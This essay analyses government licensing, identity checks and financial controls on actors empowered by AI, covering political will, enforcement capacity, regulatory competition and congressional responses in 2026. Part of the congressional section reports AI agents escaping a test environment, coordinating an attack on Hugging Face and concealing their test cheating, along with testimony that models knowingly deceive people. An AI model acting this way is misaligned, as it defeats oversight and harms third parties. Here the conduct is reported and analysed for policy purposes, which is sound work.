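# Government licensing, identity and finance controls on actors empowered by AI: political will, enforcement capacity and the risk of entrenchment

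## What the controls are and whom they are meant to stop

Governments require people and organisations to pass legal checks before they can do certain things. A doctor needs a licence to practise, a bank asks a new customer for a passport, and a company exists in law only once a public registry has recorded it. Most of these checks date from a time when operating on a large scale took a large organisation, with premises and staff that an inspector could visit. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this less true. One person with access to a capable AI system can now write commercial software, draft contracts, or run a publicity campaign in a dozen languages, work that needed paid staff a few years ago. People disagree about whether governments should make the checks stricter in response, and about who would benefit if they did.

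### Three kinds of gate

A *gate* is a legal or administrative check that an actor must pass before getting a capability, a legal status, money or access. The gates most relevant to AI are licences, identity checks, and checks by banks and company registries.

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. With a driving licence, for example, an authority tests the driver first and can withdraw the permission later. A government could similarly license the release or use of a *frontier model*, an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

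An identity check establishes who someone is, without judging whether they are competent or deserving. An airline does one when it checks a traveller's passport.

Bank and company registration checks control access to the payment system and to legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and sign contracts in its own name. Banks and other providers must establish who their customers are, a duty known as the *customer check* and often called "know your customer". If the customer is a company, the check must identify the *beneficial owner*, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. The nearly equivalent term in British law is "person with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), this may be someone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove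 directors, or steers key decisions without formally owning anything.

### What makes a gate tighter

A government can tighten a control by changing who is subject to it, how thorough the check is, who is liable when it fails, or how often violators are punished. It can tighten one of these while loosening another, so "tighter" alone is imprecise. A recent example of a changed control is at Companies House, the British company registry, which since 18 November 2025 has refused to register a new company until the directors have proved who they are.

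Companies House (2025) applies its identity check to directors and their equivalents in other kinds of firm, people with significant control, and the authorised agents who file on a company's behalf. A passive investor with 10% of the shares is not covered. If Parliament lowered the 25% shareholding threshold for significant control to 10%, many more people would have to be checked, even though the check itself would stay the same.

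Keystone Law, a firm of solicitors, describes the British reform as a move away from "untested self-reporting". Directors used to supply their own details, which the registry took largely on trust. They now verify their identity through the government's online service or an authorised agent such as an accountant. In the first year this led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The check is still fairly shallow. It establishes that the director is a real person with that name, but not where the company's money comes from, which is closer to what a bank wants to know.

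An agent who earns a fee for each application, and risks nothing if the applicant is a fraud, has little reason to check carefully or turn anyone away. British law therefore extends liability beyond the applicant. A director who acts without having their identity verified breaks the law, the company may be breaking it too, and an agent who vouches for a client is fully legally accountable for the check. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification*, a guide from the accountants' professional body, lists possible consequences for the agent, from suspension to prosecution.

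Statutes seldom mention how often offenders will be punished, yet rare punishment can cancel the effect of every other provision. A fine of £1,000 that falls on one offender in ten thousand costs the average offender ten pence. The first British prosecutions over identity verification came in September 2026, ten months after the duty began (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026). The court fined three directors (Young, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*, 2026). That is very few compared with the six to seven million people who had to verify, though many of them had not yet reached their deadline, and the registry sends reminders before it penalises anybody.

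### Whose reach has grown

An *AI-empowered actor* is a person, small group, firm or software agent that can do more because AI does work that once needed many people. The definition covers both harmless and dangerous actors, and controls that suit one actor can be useless or harmful when applied to another.

Criminal groups can use AI to reduce the labour that fraud requires, because it can write the messages and keep victims talking. City of London Police counted 956 cases of AI-linked fraud in 2025/26, up from 193, according to a headline carried by AMLP Forum, a site on money-laundering prevention. Some of that rise may reflect better labelling of cases. Criminal groups lie to pass checks, so applying checks widely does little to stop them unless the checks are thorough enough to detect the lies and the people checking have a reason to care.

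A lawful start-up is willing to tell regulators the truth and wants to get through the process quickly. Five people with AI tools may build a product that once took two hundred, but they have no compliance department, and a six-month licensing procedure can use up their money before they have sold anything. Light registration at the start, with liability for harm afterwards, suits such a company better than a long examination in advance.

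Political movements raise a different problem, because the government applying the controls may be the one the movement opposes. Even a cheap and accurate identity check creates a list of the movement's members and donors. Requiring disclosure of large donations may be reasonable, but the movement also needs legal limits on who can read the list and on what grounds an official can refuse the movement a bank account.

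The last kind of actor is an AI agent acting with little human direction, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment service. An agent has no passport and can't be imprisoned, so a control on it has to attach to the person or company that runs it. The British registration rule has this effect, although it wasn't designed for AI, because an agent can fill in every form but still needs a verified human director. The obvious way around the rule is to pay a nominee to lend their name without asking what it is for.

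Officials often cannot tell which of these actors is applying, so they are tempted to treat every applicant as a criminal.

### Why the gates still bind

A form at a bank could hold up even an actor with nearly unlimited skilled labour, because most plans need more than thinking and writing. The actor must also take payments, hire people, rent computers and sign contracts, and each of these steps needs the consent of someone else who has legal duties and something to lose. More intelligence does not produce that consent. Such checks may even matter more than before, because if preparing a business plan takes an afternoon instead of six months, a week spent on registration goes from a small part of the delay to nearly all of it.

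There are two large exceptions. First, AI can forge documents and imitate faces, so a control that checks only whether the paperwork looks right gets weaker as AI improves. Second, a control binds only those who need the thing it restricts. Once an *open-weight model* is released, its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and anyone with enough computing power can run it without permission. A licence would have to take effect before release or apply to the computing power.

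### Political will and state capacity

A control can fail because the government lacks political will or because it lacks state capacity, and these failures are easy to confuse. *Political will* is a government's readiness to adopt a control and keep it despite its drawbacks. *State capacity* is its ability to carry out the controls it has adopted, through staff, information, legal authority and reach.

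Scholars have not settled on this division. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, defined will as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. They counted capacity as part of will because, they argued, observers would otherwise mistake political ploys for will. That worry is fair, but there is good reason to keep the two ideas separate because they need different remedies. More inspectors will help a government that cannot enforce a rule, but not one that does not want to. The word "particular" in their definition is worth keeping, because will belongs to one control at one time. This is why the United States can appear twice in the table below.

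| | Capacity | Little or no capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Will** | United Kingdom: identity checks on company directors, from November 2025 | United States: order barring foreign nationals from two AI models, June 2026 |
| **Little or no will** | United States: reporting of company owners, ended August 2026 | Myanmar: controls on money laundering |

The British case is the most straightforward. After one year about 90% of live companies had complied, by the registry's own figures. The deadline seems to have done much of the work. Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, cites registry data showing that only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June, less than five months before the transition closed. (Those figures count people and the 90% counts companies, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

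The United States is an example of a government that has the capacity for a control but lacks the will. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and grades countries on them, published its evaluation of the country on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable" and found it highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven outcomes. They graded it Low on the transparency of company ownership, the same as in 2016. A state that can trace terrorist money and enforce sanctions could presumably keep a register of owners, but the United States chose to stop requiring American companies to report theirs (US Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury presented this as relief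 for small businesses, which is a respectable reason for not wanting a control.

The June order is a less clear-cut example. The US government told Anthropic, an AI developer, to keep two frontier models from every foreign national, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Apparently nobody could sort users by nationality at short notice, so the state could block everyone but could not block only foreign nationals. The case might equally belong one row down, because political will includes keeping a control once it starts to hurt, and the government lifted this one after eighteen days, according to the dates in Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

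Myanmar's place in the table is an inference. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that FATF kept the country on its high-risk list in October 2026, alongside Iran and North Korea. The listing does not establish why Myanmar failed. The civil war that followed the 2021 coup reduced the central state's reach, and the country has been on the list since 2022, which suggests that its government does not put much weight on getting off it.

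### Why a rule on paper is weak evidence

A country's laws are a poor guide to its political will and enforcement capacity. FATF (2022) found that 76% of the 120 countries it reviewed had satisfactory laws and regulations against money laundering, up from 36% in 2012. On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws, but only 9% were substantially effective in practice. These figures are several years old, but nothing in the American evaluation suggests that the gap has closed. FATF partly blamed a "tick box" approach. Its own grading may encourage this approach, because countries can pass laws before the next review much faster than they can train investigators.

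A rule can therefore go unenforced because a government lacks either the will or the capacity to enforce it. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo 2019), a study centred on Latin America, separates governments that choose not to enforce a rule from those that try and fail to win society's cooperation. It also counts as weak those rules that people obey but that change nobody's behaviour, and rules that change too often to matter. The choice not to enforce, known as forbearance, is common. *Coercion Gaps* (Holland 2020) argues that it appeals to governments because fines and seizures anger the people they fall on, even where most voters support the aim of the law. Brinks and colleagues cite Holland's estimate that official tolerance of squatting and street vending in Lima, in effect an unwritten policy, is worth around $750 million a year to the poor.

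In Italy, the rule failed at a later stage. The country has a national database of beneficial owners, but *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reported that FATF assessors criticised Italy for blocking access to it, even for law enforcement. FATF otherwise rated the country's defences broadly effective.

What a government spends and whom it punishes are better evidence of its commitment. Post and colleagues list funding and workable sanctions among the signs of commitment. But few penalties can mean either that everyone complies or that no one is checking, and only an independent test of compliance can show which.

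### Pluralism and entrenchment

Even when a government has both the will and the capacity to enforce controls, it is unclear whether the result is good. Critics of tighter controls judge the result by its effect on *pluralism*, a condition in which many independent groups can organise, compete and dissent without permission from one centre. Every control requires some form of permission, so every control reduces pluralism in this sense. Controls may also protect pluralism by stopping a fraud ring that empties the accounts of small charities, or a gang that frightens off rivals, since these too reduce the number of groups that can act freely. Brinks and colleagues argue both that no democracy works well without strong institutions and that laws create inequalities as often as they combat them.

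The danger of *entrenchment* is that a control makes it harder to challenge those who already hold market or political power. This can happen even if legislators have no bad motive. If a licence costs £200,000 in lawyers and paperwork, it takes a fifth of the capital of a start-up with £1 million but only 0.02% of the capital of a firm with £1 billion. A register can also entrench a ruling party if the party can use it to find out who funds the opposition.

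These controls raise three questions. Will governments tighten them, or loosen them to keep up with rival states? Can governments enforce tighter controls against actors who use AI? If they can, will that benefit a plural society, or the largest firms and the state itself?

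## What moves governments to tighten or loosen controls

A control can have majority support for years without becoming law. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people organise when each of them has a lot at stake, and that a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually stays unorganised. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $1 billion a year to 250 million adults and would cost five AI firms $500 million. Each adult would gain $4, too little to make calling Congress worthwhile, and can hope that someone else will call. Each firm would lose $100 million and would gladly spend a few million on lobbyists to avoid that. On Olson's theory, the rule would probably fail even though its benefits are twice its costs.

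In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that laws restricting powerful industries do sometimes pass, as when Congress imposed car safety and clean air rules in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that somebody, perhaps a senator or a campaigner, had made the public care for long enough to overcome the industry's opposition. He called this entrepreneurial politics. The rules it produces tend to be fragile, because the public loses interest after the vote while the industry keeps attending the meetings where officials settle the details.

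The same reasoning helps explain why governments loosen controls. When the United States stopped requiring companies to report their owners, small businesses knew what the form had cost them, but the people a register might have saved from fraud had no way of knowing that it could have helped them.

### Crises and unlikely allies

John Kingdon, another political scientist, put more weight on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately. Specialists refine a proposal for years, often with some other problem in mind, while elections and changes in the national mood determine what legislators will risk. A law becomes possible when all three line up, and the opportunity is usually brief. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that create these opportunities. He calls an event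 "focusing" if it is sudden, rare and harmful, and officials learn of it at about the same time as the public. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and seventeen months later Congress passed an oil-spill law that it had been arguing about for more than a decade.

If Kingdon and Birkland are right, bills should appear within weeks of an AI incident, most should be drafts written before it, and their chances of passing should fall as attention moves elsewhere.

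In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explains regulations by looking at who supports them. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle's theory predicts that rules with both kinds of supporter will pass and last, and that the details will suit the supporters who profit.

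Two kinds of cases would help distinguish these theories. One is an incident that left industry and government divided, and the other is a rule that industry accepts although no incident has forced it. AI policy now has a case close to the first in the break-in at Hugging Face, and one close to the second in the screening of DNA orders.

### Bank identity checks after September 2001

The checks that American banks now make on new customers are an example of a crisis reviving a rejected idea. In December 1998 federal regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule, which would have required banks to identify their customers, learn where their money came from and watch for unusual transactions. More than 200,000 people and organisations sent comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999. Olson's theory does not fit this well, since the opposition came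 from a large and scattered public worried about privacy. An online campaign had made objecting almost effortless, which removed the usual obstacle to such a group acting together.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the politics of financial controls. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days later, after the Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for opening accounts, under which banks had to verify each customer's identity, keep a record of how they did so, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. Much of the act's material on money laundering came from bills that had stalled before the attacks, as Kingdon would have predicted. Banks had to comply from 1 October 2003, two years after the attacks.

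Congress was unsure whether these provisions should last, so it gave itself a fast procedure, available from late 2004, for cancelling the whole money-laundering title. It abolished the procedure that same year without having used it, and the identity checks have stayed in force ever since. By 2004 the banks had already paid for the systems and staff, so repeal would have saved them less than rejection in 1999 had.

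### The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their tests.

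Politicians reacted quickly to OpenAI's disclosure. Days later, on 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills on advanced AI. Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that in August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) linked the senators' actions partly to the public resignation that week of an Anthropic researcher who thought the leading companies were behaving irresponsibly.

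By then the midterm elections were less than two months away. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). By 16 September the window for passing a law before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later the same reporters found that talks between the parties had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

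Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that existing law makes this difficult because criminal statutes usually require proof that a human being intended the act. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, where AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Several senators worried that restrictions would give China an advantage.

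President Trump's opposition probably mattered more than anything senators said to each other. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named it as an obstacle to consensus, whereas in 2001 the president had pressed Congress to act. Trump's administration was nevertheless intervening in the industry. A month before the break-in, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of export controls, voluntary testing and decisions about individual companies, with few published standards. After the break-in, the White House chose to share its new regulatory framework with only a small group of AI companies, according to Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The administration seems willing to restrain AI companies at its own discretion but reluctant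 to accept rules that would also bind it.

The break-in also led to lawsuits, which don't require a majority in Congress. An advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. The state sued on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill closest to ordinary regulation. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. The duties would grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

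The text of the FRONTIER Act predates the break-in, although the bill's date suggests a response to it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced the bill to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft in early June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In August, in response to the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

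The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A company without a working switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and a company that ignored an order would face up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", defined in the bill as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

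This would cost little for a company that runs its models on its own computers, which may be why the bill attracted sponsors from both parties. But it might have done little in July, because a shutdown order is useful only once somebody knows that something is wrong, and the agents were hiding what they had done. It also would not reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a kill switch bill of his own in September, but senators expected no early vote on it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

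Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty".

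The bill's definitions are its weak point. In the sponsors' summary, they cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A week later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Hawley's subcommittee that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people. On that evidence, the ban would cover products that companies sell today, whether or not its sponsors intended it to.

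Advocates disagreed about Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the kill switch bill but would not endorse the ban, and asked for a "more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, did endorse the ban, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, the magazine Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

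None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. If they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Other AI bills have also made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Public opinion and money

Americans wanted stricter AI rules well before July 2026. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% "too far". Pew's question included no specific drawback to regulation. Gallup included one in the spring of 2025, when it asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules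 for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. Slower development is still a vague drawback, and neither survey can show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

People seem to respond more strongly to costs they can see nearby. Cappelletti reported that a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found 53% of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. The poll also found worries about the local effects of data centres. On 16 September the House passed a bill about who pays for the power these centres use, but it would only require state regulators to *consider* charging them the full cost of new supply. In late September News From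 The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only AI legislation that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections. This fits Wilson's theory well, because millions of voters get an electricity bill every month and hardly any of them were customers of Hugging Face.

The AI industry has spent heavily on politics. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Much larger sums have gone to election groups. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for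 Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Both sums date from before the main campaign.

Opponents of regulation have a six-to-one advantage, which seems to fit Olson's prediction, but the industry is not united. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI have all called for more government oversight than Trump wants. Yandle would ask what they stand to gain. One plausible gain from the FRONTIER Act is a single national standard in place of many state ones. The bill's other main feature, which puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers, suits the big firms less well.

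### Screening of DNA orders

Companies ship synthetic DNA to laboratories around the world. Some sequences come from dangerous organisms, so a careful seller checks that the customer is legitimate, compares the order with a database of known hazards, and has a specialist review doubtful cases. Because this screening controls a physical product, it would still constrain people who used AI for the expertise. In a letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) named biological weapons as one of the dangers that reviewers of new AI models should look for, which suggests that biosecurity and AI policy now overlap closely.

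If concentrated costs explained everything, mandatory screening should have been easy to introduce, because it is cheap compared with most regulation and free screening software exists. The larger sellers formed a consortium in 2009 whose members screen voluntarily and, by the consortium's own estimate, account for about 80% of the market. They have a commercial reason to want screening required by law, because rivals who skip the checks save money. Scientists and security specialists supply the moral case, so screening has both kinds of support that the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory links to successful regulation.

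Yet at the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union required every seller to screen. American officials first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen, which left private buyers free to go elsewhere. Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make screening compulsory.

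Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve it, and sellers then normally get time to prepare, so the duty is very unlikely to bind anyone by late 2026.

The likeliest explanation for the delay is that nobody has yet caused a disaster with mail-order DNA. By contrast, after someone sent anthrax through the American mail in autumn 2001, Congress took only about nine months, until June 2002, to pass a law requiring laboratories that held dangerous pathogens to register and their staff to undergo security checks. Much the same experts support controls on mail-order DNA, but these have remained guidance or a condition of funding for more than fifteen years. The comparison is imperfect because the anthrax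 letters arrived weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Congress was ready to pass almost any security measure.

Industry opposition explains little of this delay, and the missed 2025 deadline looks more like inattention. Officials face no consequences for letting a popular but obscure policy lapse.

### Signs of lasting will

Kingdon's full explanation fits this record best. The simple version, in which a crisis produces a control, doesn't explain the Hugging Face case, where there was a serious incident and a draft law was ready, but the president was opposed and an election was close. The harm was also small compared with 2001 or the Exxon Valdez, as nobody died and the direct victim was a company. Olson and Wilson better explain which measures survive, since a mild bill on electricity advanced while stricter ones did not. Yandle's theory is weakest on DNA screening, where the coalition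 it describes exists but the law has been slow to follow, though it may still explain the contents of any AI law that passes.

The window may not have closed for good. Congress took seventeen months to legislate after the Exxon Valdez spill, and fewer than five have passed since July. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's midterm results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

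The first sign of lasting political will would be if sponsors from both parties reintroduced the FRONTIER and kill switch bills in 2027, and committees voted on them, without a new incident to prompt them. A statute would also be stronger evidence than another executive order. In May, two months before the break-in, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed Trump's reported plan to screen new models but warned him that the next administration could easily reverse an order. After that, Congress would have to pay for auditors and investigators in years when AI was out of the news, and the agency would have to penalise a large developer with friends in government and not back down.

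## Whether competition between states forces controls to loosen

Fear of losing its lead over China has already led the United States to drop at least one control, an order on frontier models that President Trump withdrew on 21 May 2026. The decision reflects an old theory in economics and law that states engage in *regulatory competition*, adjusting their rules to attract business or to avoid falling behind other states. If the theory is right about AI, public support for stricter rules may have little effect, because a government that tightened its rules would fall behind one that did not.

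### The argument and its weak points

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Controls slow down the firms that have to obey them.
2. Firms in rival states do not bear the same cost.
3. Losing the lead would hurt a country more than the controls would help it.
4. Therefore no state will tighten its controls alone.

There is decent evidence that controls slow firms down. In 2022, the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated that the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, had driven out about a third of the apps in Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in 1991 that strict rules can also strengthen firms, by pushing managers to find improvements they had overlooked. A bank might buy more from an AI developer whose products had passed a demanding test. But a developer who expected this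 could pay for a test voluntarily, so Porter's argument applies only where buyers trust no one but a public examiner.

Whether foreign rivals escape the cost of a control depends on which activity it covers. A rule about selling AI in France applies to any developer that sells there, whether it is based in Shenzhen or Paris, whereas a rule about training models in France applies only to developers that train them there. Those who argue that competition forces controls to loosen can reply that even a sales rule burdens local firms more, since a foreign firm can launch at home first and use the profits to pay for compliance later.

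The claim about losing the lead is the hardest to check. A lead may depend mostly on things other than light regulation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits American limits on chip exports with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. If hardware matters most, a short safety test would do little to shrink the lead. An accident could also cause a longer delay than a test would. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although orders had been falling before it. The usual reply is that small delays add up, and that a country might never recover from a rival's military advantage. This is a better reason to keep tests short than to have none.

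The United States tightened its controls alone. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks after withdrawing an earlier one, and that his officials then influenced the release of two leading models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. They may, but the government accepted that risk. Someone who believes that competition forces controls to loosen could still point out that the toughest of these measures, the order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, lasted only eighteen days.

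### A game with two states

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to tighten or loosen their controls on AI developers. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B tightens | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A tightens** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A loosens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tightens, A gets 3 from tightening and 4 from loosening. If B loosens, A gets 1 from tightening and 2 from loosening. Loosening is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both loosen and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tightened.

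So far the payoffs reflect only the race. Loose controls may also cause harm at home, such as a wave of fraud or an attack on the power grid, so any state that loosens now has a harm *h* subtracted from its payoff. If B tightens, A gets 3 by tightening and 4 − *h* by loosening. If B loosens, A gets 1 by tightening and 2 − *h* by loosening. Tightening is better for A in both cases once *h* exceeds 1. At *h* = 1.5, for example, A should tighten even if it is certain that B never will, because it gets 1 instead of 0.5.

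Governments act on the harm they expect, which can change suddenly. If officials believe there is a 10% chance of an accident that would do them 8 units of harm, then the expected harm, *h*, is 0.8 and they loosen controls. If an incident like the Hugging Face break-in persuades them that the chance is 20%, *h* rises to 1.6 and they tighten controls, though nothing about their rival has changed.

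The result also depends on where the harm falls. If *h* stays at 1.5 but half of the harm crosses the border, a state that loosens bears only 0.75 of the 1.5 it causes, so loosening dominates again. When both loosen, each also suffers 0.75 from the other's loosening and ends up with 0.5, far below the 3 each would get if both tightened. Rivalry is therefore most dangerous for hazards that spread, such as an engineered pathogen. A government has more reason to act alone against fraud that mostly harms its own citizens.

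The game has only one round, but states deal with each other repeatedly, and the threat of loosening in return can keep them to a bargain. With the original payoffs, a state that breaks the bargain gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it benefits only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. A government facing an election might discount the future that heavily. The threat also fails if the other side cannot detect the cheating, and loosening is easy to hide when it consists of not enforcing a rule.

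The game also treats each state as a single decision-maker, whereas Olson's theory suggests that officials will hear more from the firms that gain from loose rules than from the people harmed by them. Finally, the game includes only one kind of tightening, but a ban on exporting chips and a safety test for domestic developers affect a rival quite differently.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

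The best-known claim of a "race to the bottom" concerns Delaware. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that the state had attracted large companies by writing corporate law that favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them, so bad law should drive companies away. Scholars still disagree about who was right.

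The evidence of competition is clearer for taxes. The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32% in 2000 to under 24% in 2020, and the fall is usually explained in large part by competition for investment. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati examined labour standards in 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that countries tended to lower their standards when others did. The effect was stronger in enforcement than in the laws themselves, which a government can leave unchanged while quietly sending out fewer inspectors.

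The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them because they could not afford to lose so large a market. In 1990 Congress adopted limits close to California's for the whole country. Vogel called this the "California effect". Firms that already meet a strict rule have a motive to see it extended to their rivals, as do the DNA sellers who screen their orders.

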